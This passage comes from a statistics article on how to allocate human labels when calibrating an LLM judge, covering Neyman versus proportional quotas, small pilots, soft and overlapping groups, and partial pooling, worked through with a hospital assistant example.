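The resulting variance is 0.000417. Proportional quotas on the same budget would be 164/82/27, with a variance of 0.000422, about 1 per cent higher. The usual "optimal" rule, Neyman allocation that ignores prices, would give quotas of about 82/102/27 and a variance of 0.000455, which is worse than proportional allocation. The replies that the judge scores least reliably are also the ones for which the hospital needs expensive readers, so low reliability raises their quota while high cost lowers it. This combination may be common, since specialised subjects tend to be hard for judges too.

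### How much grouping and quotas can gain

Grouping and unequal quotas produce separate gains. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) separates these gains algebraically for randomised trials in which people and a language model score essays. The results also apply to estimating a single average.

In the three-region example, the hospital could have drawn its 300 replies from the pool without regard to region and still corrected the judge with the average residual. The relevant σ² would then be the variance of the residuals over the whole pool, 0.177, of which 0.115 comes from scatter within regions and 0.062 from differences between the regions' average residuals. Sampling each region in proportion to its size eliminates the 0.062, because every region then supplies exactly its share of the residuals. This cuts the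 variance of the estimate by 35 per cent, from 0.000590 to 0.000383, and doesn't require the hospital to estimate any standard deviations.

Grouping helps most when the judge's bias differs between groups. Differences in response quality help in this setting only if the judge misses them, because the judge's known averages already account for the rest. Fisch and colleagues prove that, in large samples, sampling each group in proportion to its size can't raise the variance of an estimated average, however badly the evaluator chose the groups.

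The extra gain from Neyman quotas depends only on how unequal the residual standard deviations are:

share of variance removed = 1 − (sum of Wσ)² / (sum of Wσ²)

In the example, this is 1 − 0.0961/0.115, or 16 per cent. The gain is modest, even though errors in medical advice are two and a half times as widely scattered as those in another region, because every label moved to medical advice is taken from another region, and the loss of precision there offsets part of the benefit.

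Mozer and colleagues confirmed this pattern by simulation. They generated populations of 1,000 documents in four groups and varied the judge's bias, its scatter, its overall accuracy, the group sizes and the number of human labels, for 810 combinations. Grouping helped when bias differed between groups, Neyman quotas helped when scatter differed, and neither did much harm when the groups did not differ. Neyman quotas had the greatest advantage when there were few labels. The simulations set these quotas from the true standard deviations, so the results show the most that Neyman quotas could achieve.

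Mozer and colleagues say that, in the best cases, Neyman quotas usually reduce the variance by 5 to 10 per cent compared with proportional quotas. The gain is often smaller. In one of their essay collections, the residual variances of the eight groups ranged from 0.26 to 0.64, but the formula above gives a gain of just over 1 per cent. This is because the formula uses the square roots of the variances, which differ less than the variances themselves, and because the groups with the most extreme values contained few of the essays.

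Kim fixes the precision instead of the budget and asks how many labels an evaluator can save. In one example, a pool of 1,000 responses has two equal groups, and the judge explains 80 per cent of the variance in human scores in one and 30 per cent in the other. To match the precision of 200 human labels without a judge, the evaluator needs at least 94 labels, 33 in the group where the judge is good and 61 in the other. Kim compares this with a design that reaches the same precision with 195 labels, 150 in the first group and 45 in the second. That comparison overstates the benefit of the optimal design, because the 195-label design puts most of its labels in the group where the judge is already good. Under Kim's formula, sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101 labels, so the optimal design saves about 7 per cent compared with equal-rate sampling.

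In Kim's examples, unequal sampling saves up to 12.9 per cent of the labels when the judge explains 80 per cent of the variance in one group and 10 per cent in the other. When the judge explains 60 and 30 per cent, the saving barely exceeds 2 per cent. Mozer and colleagues reach similar figures by a different method. Savings above 10 per cent require a judge that is excellent on a large part of the pool and poor on another large part.

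### The limit of twice the data

The judge in the three-region example makes 300 labels worth about 940, roughly three times as many. A gain this large may not be achievable when the model under evaluation is new and strong. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased way of combining judge scores with human labels can make the labels worth more than twice their number, however many judge scores are used.

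The theorem applies when the judge and people both give pass/fail verdicts and the labels are a random sample. A slightly weaker version holds when the judge gives continuous scores. The proof uses the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. With unlimited judge scores, the number of labels needed falls by a fraction ρ², which is at most one half if the judge is no more accurate than the model.

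Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of a set of two-option questions correctly. The judge answers the same questions, also gets 80 per cent right, and passes the model's answer when it matches its own. In the best case, the judge is right on every question that the model gets wrong. Its own mistakes then all fall on questions that the model got right, so it catches every error but also rejects a quarter of the correct answers. ρ² is 0.375, and 300 labels combined with the judge's verdicts are as informative as 480 labels alone. In the worst case, the judge makes the same mistakes as the model, so it passes every answer and its verdicts add no information. In both cases, the judge's verdict is correct for 80 per cent of answers. Dorner and colleagues conclude more generally that the agreement rate does not meaningfully limit either the judge's bias or the possible saving.

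They also measured the savings on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, and on MT-Bench. The savings in labels seldom exceeded a factor of two, and did so only when a leading model judged a much weaker one. Evaluators may therefore save many labels when testing an older, small model, but should expect savings of less than a factor of two when testing the newest one.

An evaluator with pass/fail labels can apply the theorem within each region, though it does not apply directly to the hospital's five-point scores or to quotas that differ between regions. In any region where the judge is no more accurate than the model, σ after the best correction is at least 71 per cent (√0.5) of the standard deviation of the human labels. If this holds in every region and the human labels vary equally in all of them, the largest σ is at most 1.41 times the smallest. The gain from Neyman quotas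 then can't exceed 3 per cent, whatever the regions' sizes. Larger gains would need regions where the judge is more accurate than the model or regions with very different pass rates.

### Labelling directly or calibrating the judge

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, ask whether an evaluator should use human labels on the judge at all. The alternative is to label a random sample of the model's answers and report the share that are correct. Their judge-based method uses labels to estimate two rates: the judge's *sensitivity* s, the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its *false-positive rate* α, the share of incorrect answers that it accepts. If the judge accepts a share q of all answers, the model's accuracy is

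accuracy = (q − α) / (s − α)

If a judge with a sensitivity (s) of 0.95 and a false-positive rate (α) of 0.5 accepts 86 per cent of answers, the estimated share of correct answers is (0.86 − 0.5) / (0.95 − 0.5), or 80 per cent. Dividing by s − α magnifies any error in the estimated rates, so a judge that accepts many wrong answers needs a lot of calibration.

Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. Calibrating the judge took fewer human labels than direct labelling in only 6 of the 56 pairings. It never did on MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images. The most favourable pairing was GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, where direct labelling took 1.45 times as many labels as calibrating the judge. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, its verdicts were 84 per cent accurate, but calibrating it took four times as many labels as direct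 labelling. As in Dorner and colleagues' work, the judge helped most when it was much stronger than the model it judged.

The cost of running the judge narrows the advantage further. For GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, calibration is cheaper once a human label costs more than about 9 cents. In the other five favourable pairings, the break-even price ranges from 34 cents to $21.55. These figures exclude the cost of finding enough incorrect answers to calibrate the judge, which would be high for an accurate model.

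This result does not carry over directly to PPI. The calculation assumes that the evaluator calibrates the judge on separate sets of correct and incorrect answers and chooses the size of each set, so the labels give no direct evidence of how often the model is right. PPI labels a random sample and uses it both to measure accuracy and to correct the judge. For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.5, and with unlimited judge scores, matching the precision of 100 direct labels would take about 232 calibration labels with separate sets, but only 73 labels with PPI and the best *b*. Choi and colleagues' comparison is a good argument against calibrating a judge on separate sets, but it does not show that judge scores are worthless when the evaluator labels at random.

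### Guessing σ

Neyman allocation requires the residual standard deviations, σ, before the evaluator has collected the labels needed to calculate them, so the evaluator has to estimate σ from an earlier evaluation, a pilot round or indirect evidence.

A roughly correct guess is good enough. Suppose the hospital guesses standard deviations of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4 for its regions, when the true values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. Its quotas become 159/106/35 and the variance is 0.000349, which is still more than half of the possible improvement over proportional quotas. But if it confuses the first two regions and guesses 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, the quotas become 225/45/30 and the variance rises to 0.000617. That is 61 per cent higher than under proportional allocation, whereas correct guesses would have lowered the variance by only 16 per cent.

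Small pilots can produce errors of this kind. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (2022) simulates experiments with two treatment arms, which are mathematically like two regions of equal size. A pilot of 20 observations sets the quotas for a main round of 1,000. When the arms had equal standard deviations, equal quotas were best, and setting quotas from the pilot instead raised the mean-squared error by 2.9 per cent for normally distributed outcomes and by up to 26 per cent for other distributions. With a pilot of 50, the increase was between 1.5 and 13 per cent. Such losses could cancel the gains that Kim and Mozer and colleagues calculate.

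The worst case is a pilot in which a region shows no variation. *When and How to Pilot* (2026), also about two-arm experiments, points out that an estimated standard deviation of zero leaves one arm with no observations in the main round, and that a value close to zero can make the variance very large. The hospital faces this risk with factual answers, where its judge errs on 4 per cent of replies. A pilot of 20 labels would contain no errors 44 per cent of the time. The Neyman rule would then assign no further labels to factual answers, which make up 60 per cent of the pool. If the hospital reused those 20 labels, factual answers alone would contribute 0.00072 to the variance, nearly twice the total under proportional quotas.

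Choi and colleagues prevent this in their pilot, which estimates how often a model is correct, by adding half a success and half a failure to each group's results. Ten correct answers out of ten then give an estimated standard deviation of 0.21 instead of zero. A minimum quota for every group also helps. *Bayesian Optimal Sample Design for Surveys with Heteroscedasticity* (2026) sets a minimum of four units per group and also allows for the pilot's uncertainty. It chooses the quotas with the lowest expected error given the pilot results, rather than treating the estimated standard deviations as exact.

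Pilot labels can be reused, but simply averaging them with the later ones can introduce bias, because the pilot's results determined how many later labels each region received. Choi and colleagues add up the observed values of the pilot responses and use the later sample to estimate the total for the remaining responses. The sum of these two totals is an unbiased estimate of the overall total.

An evaluator can also guess σ without a pilot if the judge reports how confident it is. Suppose the labels are pass/fail and the judge's score is its estimated probability p that a person would pass the reply. If those probabilities are accurate, the variance of the residual for one reply is p(1 − p), and averaging this over a region gives σ². A region where the judge always gives 0.9 would have a σ of 0.3, and one where it always gives 0.6 would have a σ of 0.49. Fisch and colleagues propose a general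 form of this calculation and prove that, in large samples, the confidence intervals remain valid even if the judge's confidence is wrong, provided that every region receives some share of the labels. But the quotas may still be poor, because if the judge is confidently wrong about medical advice, for example, that region would get too few labels.

Proportional allocation does not require a guess of σ. Choi and colleagues show that, for pass/fail labels, it minimises a worst-case bound on the estimate's error that does not depend on σ. Mozer and colleagues recommend it as the default for most applications. They suggest that an evaluator who wants to try Neyman quotas label a random 5 to 10 per cent of the pool as a pilot.

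Evaluators who have some evidence about σ but don't fully trust it can set quotas halfway between the two. For the hospital, correct guesses would then cut the variance by 13 per cent instead of 16. Confusing factual answers with medical advice would raise it by 19 per cent instead of 61.

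## Sampling theory for soft and overlapping groups

In setting quotas for its three regions, the hospital assumes that every reply belongs to exactly one region, but some replies belong to more than one. If someone who has taken too many tablets asks the assistant whether they need to see a doctor, the reply is both medical advice and part of a crisis conversation. The hospital could assign it to one region, divide it between the two with weights that sum to one (*soft membership*), or count it in full in both (*overlapping groups*).

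### What a forced choice loses

Suppose 400 of the hospital's 10,000 replies both give medical advice and belong to a crisis conversation, and these are the assistant's worst replies.

| Replies | Number | Average human score |
|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | 6,000 | 4.4 |
| Medical advice only | 2,800 | 3.7 |
| Crisis only | 800 | 3.45 |
| Medical advice in a crisis | 400 | 2.2 |

If the hospital files 200 of the mixed replies under each region, it gets the same averages as in the three-region example, 3.6 for medical advice and 3.2 for crisis conversations. But all 1,200 replies to people in crisis average 3.03, and neither regional average shows that the mixed replies average 2.2.

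Forced choices cause larger errors when the filing rule is related to the scores. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, study this problem in lending, where an auditor may not know applicants' race and has to infer it from where they live. In one of their examples, 70 of the 100 people in a rich neighbourhood belong to group A and 30 to group B, and a poor neighbourhood has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70 per cent for A and 30 per cent for B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns every applicant to the larger group in their neighbourhood finds a gap of 100 points. Counting each applicant as 0.7 of their neighbourhood's larger group and 0.3 of the other gives the correct 40.

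### Where memberships come from

*Mixture models* express membership as a probability. The evaluator turns each reply into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A Gaussian mixture model represents each group as a bell-shaped cloud of embeddings, and the clouds may overlap. To find a reply's membership in a group, the model multiplies the group's share of the pool by the density of its cloud at that reply, then divides by the sum of these products over all groups. Suppose medical advice makes up 30 per cent of the pool and crisis conversations 10 per cent, and their densities at one reply are in the ratio 7 to 9. The products are in the ratio 2.1 to 0.9, so the reply's membership is 0.7 in medical advice and 0.3 in crisis conversations if no other cloud reaches that point.

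*Topic models* produce proportions. The best known, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each document as a blend of topics and estimates how much of the text comes from each. A membership of 0.7 means that roughly 70 per cent of the reply is about medicine, whereas in a mixture model it means that the reply is probably medical advice but might not be.

A multi-label classifier assigns membership in each region separately, so a reply's memberships need not sum to one. For example, a mixed reply can have a membership of 1 in both medical advice and crisis.

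Rezaee, Ziabakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *SCPP*, collect 42 soft-clustering methods in one software library. Seven of the methods produce memberships that need not sum to one, and three others assign each item to a single group but report the result in the format of a soft membership. An evaluator should therefore check which kind a method produces before using the formulas below. Rezaee and colleagues also warn that several common measures of a soft grouping capture only how decisively it assigns items. A method that puts every item entirely in one group gets a perfect score on these measures, even if the groups are meaningless.

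Mixture probabilities can be too close to 0 or 1. Suppose one set of features favours medical advice over crisis by 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. If a second set repeats the same information and the model treats it as independent evidence, the odds become 16 to 1 and the probability 0.94. The numbers in an embedding are often correlated, but a model that ignores the correlations takes much less computation to fit. Hur, Nath and Allen (2026), in *Inference for Clustering*, use such a model for gene data with 2,000 dimensions to reduce computation.

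Hur and colleagues measure the uncertainty of group labels. For each item, they construct a *conformal set*, a list of groups that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. Sets calibrated on hard labels contained the true group too rarely, and larger samples did not fix this. The researchers also warn that soft labels may be poorly calibrated. A simpler way to build the sets is to add up an item's mixture probabilities, largest first, until they reach 90 per cent. In the simulations, this made the sets too large, so the results are not evidence that the probabilities are overconfident. But the simulated data came from mixture models of the type being fitted, and an evaluator can't assume that embeddings do. Hur and colleagues prove that their own method reaches its target in large samples if the mixture model is correct, and they conjecture that the same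 holds for many other clustering methods.

Nath, Hur and Allen (2026), in *Weighted Conformal Clustering*, come closer to an evaluator's situation. They fitted a mixture model to a learned ten-number representation of images of handwritten digits. Their method gave only 45.3 per cent of the test images a set containing a single group. The sets contained the correct digit 87.2 per cent of the time on average, slightly below the 90 per cent target, even after a correction for errors in the estimated labels. Regions of model behaviour probably have vaguer boundaries than digits do.

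An evaluator can check calibration by drawing a random sample of replies whose medical membership is about 0.7 and having people tag them. If the memberships are accurate probabilities, people should tag about 70 per cent of the sample as medical.

### The soft regional mean

Let rᵢₖ be the membership of response i in region k, and yᵢ the human label that response i has or would get. The soft regional mean is

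soft mean of region k = Σrᵢₖyᵢ / Σrᵢₖ

with both sums over the whole pool. If each of the hospital's mixed replies counts as half medical advice and half crisis, the means are 3.6 and 3.2. If each counts in full in both regions, the same formula gives 3.51 and 3.03.

These pairs of numbers measure different things. A hospital that wants to know how well the assistant treats people in crisis should give full weight to every reply to someone in crisis, whatever else the reply is about. Splitting a reply between regions makes sense when its parts belong to different regions, or when the whole reply belongs to one region but the evaluator doesn't know which.

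The hospital has labels for only some of the replies, so it needs the *inclusion probability* πᵢ, the chance that response i gets a human label. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, give an estimate for groups in which every membership is 0 or 1. Their formula also works for fractions:

estimate for region k = [Σrᵢₖfᵢ over the pool + Σrᵢₖ(yᵢ − fᵢ)/πᵢ over the labelled responses] / Σrᵢₖ over the pool

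Here fᵢ is the judge's score, so yᵢ − fᵢ is the residual. Dividing by πᵢ compensates for the responses that nobody labelled, so a labelled response that had a 4.6 per cent chance of selection counts as about 22 responses.

Suppose such a reply is 0.7 medical and 0.3 crisis, and has a residual of −1. It subtracts about 15.3 from the medical total and 6.6 from the crisis total. If the memberships add up to 3,000 in the medical region and 1,000 in the crisis region, the medical estimate falls by 0.005 and the crisis estimate by 0.007. The label affects the crisis estimate more, despite the reply's lower membership there, because the crisis region is smaller.

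The soft mean can be misleading when memberships are guesses about a hidden category. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, the lender approves group B slightly more often than group A within each neighbourhood, but approves more people overall in the rich neighbourhood. The true gap is 10 points in favour of A. Forced assignment gives a gap of 46 points, and the soft means differ by 18.4. Soft membership removes most of the error from forced assignment, but some remains because the weights depend only on the neighbourhood, while approval rates also differ between groups within each neighbourhood.

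Chen and colleagues prove that this bias in a group's mean equals

bias = −(average covariance between true membership and outcome among items with the same features) / (group's share of the pool)

More data does not remove the bias, as *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) emphasises. For the hospital, the covariance would be zero if crisis replies and other replies with the same embedding got the same average score from people. If the crisis replies scored worse, the soft mean would make the assistant look better in a crisis than it is. The hospital could correct this by having people record the region when they score a reply. The problem doesn't arise when membership is a matter of definition, as with topic proportions, because the soft mean is then the quantity the evaluator wants to know.

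### Why poor groups cost precision and not validity

In the average over the whole pool, every response has a weight of 1, so the memberships affect the estimate only through the choice of inclusion probabilities. The estimate is unbiased if every unit has an inclusion probability above zero (Tillé and Wilhelm, 2016, *Probability Sampling Designs*). A response contributes its residual divided by πᵢ with probability πᵢ, and otherwise contributes nothing, so its average contribution is the residual. The hospital could group its replies by day of the week and still get an unbiased average.

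Tillé and Wilhelm add that a sample need not be a miniature of the population. They recommend selecting more of the units that contribute most to the variance. Poor groups direct labels to the wrong units and so raise the variance. If the hospital selects each reply independently, a design called *Poisson sampling*, the variance of the overall estimate is

variance = (1/N²) × Σeᵢ²(1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ

where N is the size of the pool and eᵢ is the residual. A reply with a residual of 1 adds about 32 to the sum if its inclusion probability is 3 per cent, but 999 if it is 0.1 per cent. The evaluator may not notice, because a sample that misses such replies also makes the residuals look less variable than they are. The confidence interval is then too narrow. Setting a minimum inclusion probability, such as 1 per cent, limits the damage.

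Poisson sampling also makes the number of labels random. With an expected 300 labels, the hospital would usually get between 267 and 333. Tillé and Wilhelm describe *conditional Poisson sampling*, which fixes the number while keeping the chosen inclusion probabilities, but is harder to carry out.

The estimate is unbiased only if the evaluator uses the correct inclusion probabilities, which are easy to get wrong when groups overlap. *Complex sampling designs* (2019) describes surveys that draw separate samples from overlapping lists, so the same unit can be selected more than once. Suppose the hospital independently selects 5 per cent of the replies tagged medical and 4 per cent of those tagged crisis. A reply with both tags has an inclusion probability of 0.05 + 0.04 − 0.05 × 0.04, or 8.8 per cent. If the hospital divided the residual for such a reply by 0.05, these replies would count 1.76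 times as much as they should, biasing the estimate.

### Adding regional means

When each mixed reply is split equally between its two regions, weighting each region's mean by its share of the pool still gives the correct overall average of 4.04. This works whenever each reply's memberships sum to one.

With overlapping groups, the shares are 0.60, 0.32 and 0.12, which add up to 1.04. The same calculation gives 4.13, because the mixed replies count twice. Dividing by 1.04 gives 3.97, which is too low because the worst replies still have double weight. The hospital can subtract the overlap's contribution, 0.04 × 2.2 = 0.088, from 4.13, or estimate the overall average directly from all the labels.

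Labelling a mixed reply affects two regional estimates, so their errors are correlated and their uncertainties don't simply add up, even when the soft memberships sum to one. Ma and Candès show that the covariance comes entirely from the replies the groups share, and that the best inclusion probabilities differ from those for separate groups.

### How often to sample a mixed response

In Poisson sampling, the best inclusion probability for a response is proportional to the square root of its expected squared residual. Ma and Candès derive the rule in this form, which is Neyman allocation with every response as its own group. To use it, the evaluator has to predict each response's squared residual before anyone labels it.

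Soft memberships can supply that prediction. *Semiparametric robust mixture of experts based on nonparametric maximum likelihood* (2026) describes a standard model in which an item's features determine its probability of belonging to each group, and each group has its own average pattern and scatter. The rule below applies that model to judge residuals and combines it with the square-root rule, a combination that neither paper derives or tests.

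Let mₖ be the mean residual in region k and σₖ² the variance of the residuals. The expected residual of response i is the membership-weighted average of the regional means:

m̄ᵢ = Σrᵢₖmₖ

The evaluator first adds m̄ᵢ to the judge's score, which removes the predictable part of the error. The expected square of what remains is

sᵢ² = Σrᵢₖσₖ² + Σrᵢₖ(mₖ − m̄ᵢ)²

with both sums over regions. The first term is the average scatter within the regions. The second arises because the evaluator doesn't know which region's bias applies to the response. The inclusion probability is then

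πᵢ = number of labels × sᵢ / (sum of s over the pool)

with a cap at 1. Without the adjustment to the judge's score, the evaluator would have to add m̄ᵢ² to sᵢ², because Poisson sampling doesn't automatically cancel a constant bias as fixed quotas do.

In the three-region example, the variance is 0.25 for medical replies and 0.16 for crisis replies. If the mean residuals are equal, a reply that is 0.7 medical and 0.3 crisis has an sᵢ² of 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.223, so its s is 0.47. Across the hospital's 10,000 replies, s averages 0.31 and sums to about 3,100, so with 300 labels this reply has an inclusion probability of about 4.6 per cent. That is between the 4.8 per cent for a purely medical reply and the 3.9 per cent for a purely crisis one, which are the rates that the Neyman quotas give.

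If the mean residuals are +0.1 and −0.2, the second term adds 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3² = 0.019, and s rises to 0.49. With the hospital's actual mean residuals, −0.5 for medical advice and +0.2 for crisis conversations, s rises to 0.57 and the inclusion probability to 5.5 per cent. The mixed reply should then be more likely to be selected than either pure type, because the judge's mean residuals have opposite signs in the two regions.

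This depends on treating a membership as a probability. If the reply is a blend, its residual might instead be 0.7 of a medical residual plus 0.3 of an independent crisis residual, which would make s only 0.37 and the inclusion probability 3.6 per cent. The combination could also be harder for the judge than either subject alone, and neither formula allows for that. With enough mixed replies, the evaluator can treat them as a separate group and measure their variance. Ma and Candès suggest the same division for two overlapping groups: the first only, the second only, and both. Dividing replies this way soon becomes impractical with more groups, since ten tags have 1,024 possible combinations.

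The hospital needs a pilot to estimate mₖ and σₖ². It can fit the regional means that best predict the pilot residuals when weighted by membership, then fit the variances to the remaining squared errors in the same way. With three regions, it has to estimate only six numbers, however many responses there are. Ma and Candès warn that choosing a separate probability for every response from noisy uncertainty scores can be unstable. Soft groups reduce that risk by restricting how the probabilities can vary. But if two regions have nearly the same membership pattern, a small pilot can't separate their means or variances.

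Overconfident memberships have little effect on this rule. If a reply that is really 0.8 medical and 0.2 crisis is recorded as 0.94 and 0.06, its inclusion probability falls only from 5.4 to 5.0 per cent under the hospital's mean residuals. The error matters more for the crisis average, where the reply loses more than two thirds of its weight.

### How many labels each region has

One label can count towards several regional estimates. Suppose the hospital treats each mixed reply as 0.5 medical and 0.5 crisis when it sets the inclusion probabilities, but counts it in full in both regions when it reports the results. It can expect to label 114 factual answers, 133 replies that are only medical advice, 31 that are only crisis conversations and 22 that are both. The crisis region has about 52 labels and the medical region about 155. The three regional totals add to about 322, although the hospital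 pays for only 300 labels.

Labels with unequal weights contain less information than the same number with equal weights. A common approximation in survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish, is

effective number of labels = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

where wᵢ = rᵢₖ/πᵢ and the sums are over the labelled responses. For the hospital's crisis region, it gives about 51. The loss is small because the inclusion probabilities in the region are similar.

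Fractional memberships can reduce the effective sample size further. Suppose 40 labelled replies are entirely in a region and 60 have a membership of 0.3, all with the same inclusion probability. The effective sample size is then 58² / 45.4, or about 74, for the soft mean, which includes the partial members. An evaluator who wanted the average of the full members alone would have only 40 labels.

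Using the judge's scores alongside the human labels can increase statistical power. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) measures this gain in *effective human labels*, the number that a human-only evaluation would need for the same power. It recommends a judge whose squared correlation with human labels is at least 0.4, the level at which each human label counts as about 1.5 effective labels. If the judge reached that level on crisis conversations, the region's 51 labels would be equivalent to about 76. The correlation has to be measured in that region, not across the whole pool.

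Effective counts also depend on the baseline. Ma and Candès compare each method with uniform sampling, and in their simulations the gain looked larger when the difficult group was small. They point out that this is partly because uniform sampling gives a small group very few labels.

Effective counts for overlapping regions draw partly on the same labels. In the hospital's design, the crisis and medical estimates have standard errors of about 0.062 and 0.040, and their errors have a correlation of about 0.24. A shared label tends to move both estimates in the same direction, so some of the error cancels when the hospital compares the regions. The standard error of the difference is 0.065, but ignoring the overlap would give 0.074. For the sum of the two estimates, ignoring the overlap would understate the uncertainty.

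The number of labels in a region is also random unless the evaluator fixes a quota for it. An evaluator who decides after labelling to report on crisis conversations in Welsh may find only three labels there. *Small Area Estimation of Health Outcomes* (2020) describes the same difficulty in health surveys that report results for areas other than those used to draw the sample. Evaluators who know in advance which regional averages they want can plan for all of them at once. *Optimal two-phase sampling designs for generalized raking estimators with multiple parameters* (2025) does this by minimising the sum of the variances of several estimates.

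### Partial pooling

When a region has few labels, its average residual is noisy, and labels from other regions may help. *Partial pooling* moves the region's estimate towards the average of all regions, and moves it further when the region's own evidence is weaker:

pooled estimate = B × regional estimate + (1 − B) × average over regions

B = τ² / (τ² + v)

Here v is the sampling variance of the regional estimate and τ² is the variance of the true regional values.

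It makes more sense to pool residuals than human scores. The judge has scored every response, so its averages contain some information about real differences in quality between regions. Pooling residuals preserves those differences and assumes only that the judge makes roughly similar errors across regions.

Suppose a small region has eight labels with an average residual of +0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so v is 0.08. If the average over regions is 0 and τ is 0.2, then B is one third and the pooled estimate is +0.2. With 80 labels and the same average, B would be 0.83 and the pooled estimate +0.5.

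If the regions' true mean residuals vary as assumed, pooling reduces the expected mean-squared error for the eight-label region from 0.08 to 0.027. That is an average over regions, and pooling can increase the error for an unusual one. For example, if the region's true mean residual is +0.6, pooling raises its mean-squared error to about 0.17, and an interval centred on the pooled estimate may miss the true value much more often than stated. An evaluator looking for the one region where a judge fails badly should therefore report the unpooled estimate as well.

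Pooling also requires an estimate of τ, which is unreliable with only three regions. The simple formula for B treats the regional estimates as independent, but overlap can make them correlated. The pooled regional estimates may no longer add up to the overall average, so the evaluator should estimate that average separately.

The same method can also keep the Neyman rule from giving a region a quota of zero because its pilot sample happened to contain no judge errors. It moves the region's estimated variance towards the average of the other regions.

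### When soft groups should help

Soft groups probably make little difference to estimates of the overall average. Suppose the hospital sets inclusion probabilities as if half of the 400 mixed replies were purely medical and half purely crisis, then corrects the judge's scores as it would with soft memberships. The variance is about 0.5 per cent higher than with the soft rule. If all 4,000 of its medical and crisis replies were equal mixtures, the variance would still be only about 2 per cent higher. Errors in a small pilot could easily raise the variance by more than that.

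Soft memberships help more when the judge overrates responses in some regions and underrates them in others, and many responses fall between regions. The membership-weighted correction m̄ᵢ then changes gradually from one region to the next, whereas a hard boundary applies a region's full correction to a response that barely belongs to it. This helps only if the judge's errors follow the memberships, which they may not do even when the grouping describes the subject matter well.

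Overlapping groups are useful when evaluators need results for each region, for example when a hospital wants to know about all crisis conversations and all medical advice. A single sample can cover both, and each mixed reply counts towards both estimates. If few responses are mixed, or the judge behaves much the same in every region, hard groups with proportional quotas are simpler and work almost as well. Hard groups are also safer when the pilot is too small to estimate several regional means and variances. Evaluators can still report results for overlapping regions afterwards, using the inclusion probabilities from the hard design. Methods such as multicalibration can also correct a judge on many overlapping groups without changing how the labels were drawn.

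## How the purpose of the evaluation changes the allocation

Neyman quotas minimise the error of the estimated average over the whole pool. The hospital may instead want, for example, a reliable figure for each region, a collection of harmful replies, or a decision on whether to install a new version of the assistant. Quotas that are best for one of these aims can be poor for another.

### Regional precision against overall precision

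Suppose the hospital goes back to three separate regions and wants an equally precise average for each. A region's corrected average has a variance of σ²/n, so equal precision requires quotas in proportion to the residual variance σ², whatever the region's share of the pool. *Strategy to select most efficient RCT samples based on observational data* (2022), which concerns the choice of participants for randomised trials, gives this rule and a family of compromises:

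quota proportional to Wᵏ × σ²⁻ᵏ

W is the region's share, and k runs from 0 (equal precision) to 1 (Neyman allocation). The table shows the precision of estimates from 300 labels on the hospital's pool, with 95 per cent margins of error in points on the five-point scale.

| Design | Quotas (factual/medical/crisis) | Variance of overall average | Overall margin | Factual margin | Medical margin | Crisis margin |
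|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 180/90/30 | 0.00038 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Neyman (k = 1) | 116/145/39 | 0.00032 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.081 | 0.126 |
| Halfway (k = ½) | 61/169/70 | 0.00039 | 0.039 | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.094 |
| Equal precision (k = 0) | 27/167/107 | 0.00069 | 0.051 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.076 |

(The last row of quotas adds up to 301 because of rounding.)

Allocating labels for equal precision more than doubles the variance of the overall average compared with Neyman allocation, because it leaves only 27 labels for the 6,000 factual answers. The halfway design is a better compromise. It estimates the overall average about as precisely as proportional allocation does, and its margin of error for crisis conversations is a third narrower.

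An evaluator can also weight each error by its importance and minimise the total, as *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation* recommends when both regional and overall figures are priorities. For the hospital, minimising the overall variance plus *b* times the sum of the regional variances gives quotas proportional to σ√(W² + *b*). Setting *b* to zero gives Neyman allocation, and a very large *b* gives quotas proportional to σ alone.

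"Equal precision" can also mean equal relative error, as *An eigenproblem approach to optimal equal-precision sample allocation in subpopulations* (2015) defines it. The two definitions lead to similar allocations for averages on a five-point scale, but can lead to opposite ones for rates. Suppose 20 per cent of replies in one region are harmful and 1 per cent in another, and the hospital uses only human labels. Getting the same margin of error in percentage points takes about one sixteenth as many labels in the second region as in the first, while getting the same margin as a fraction of the rate takes about 25 times as many.

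### Minimum quotas

Often each regional average only needs to reach a set level of precision. If the hospital wants every regional average to within 0.1 points, the quotas must be at least 16, 97 and 62. Neyman allocation already exceeds the first two. Raising crisis conversations from 39 labels to 62 and dividing the other 238 by the Neyman rule increases the overall variance by only about 4 per cent. Some US Census Bureau surveys are similar. Baker and Chesnut, in *Alternative Optimization Techniques for Sample Allocation in Surveys*, describe fixed budgets that go first to meeting the sub-national requirements and then to the national estimate.

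Without a minimum quota, a theoretically optimal design can leave a small region with no labels. Molefe (2022) reports this result from several studies of surveys that cover small areas and use data from some areas to improve estimates for others. Simpler designs that sampled every area came close to the optimal error, so a minimum quota may add little error even when the optimal quota is zero.

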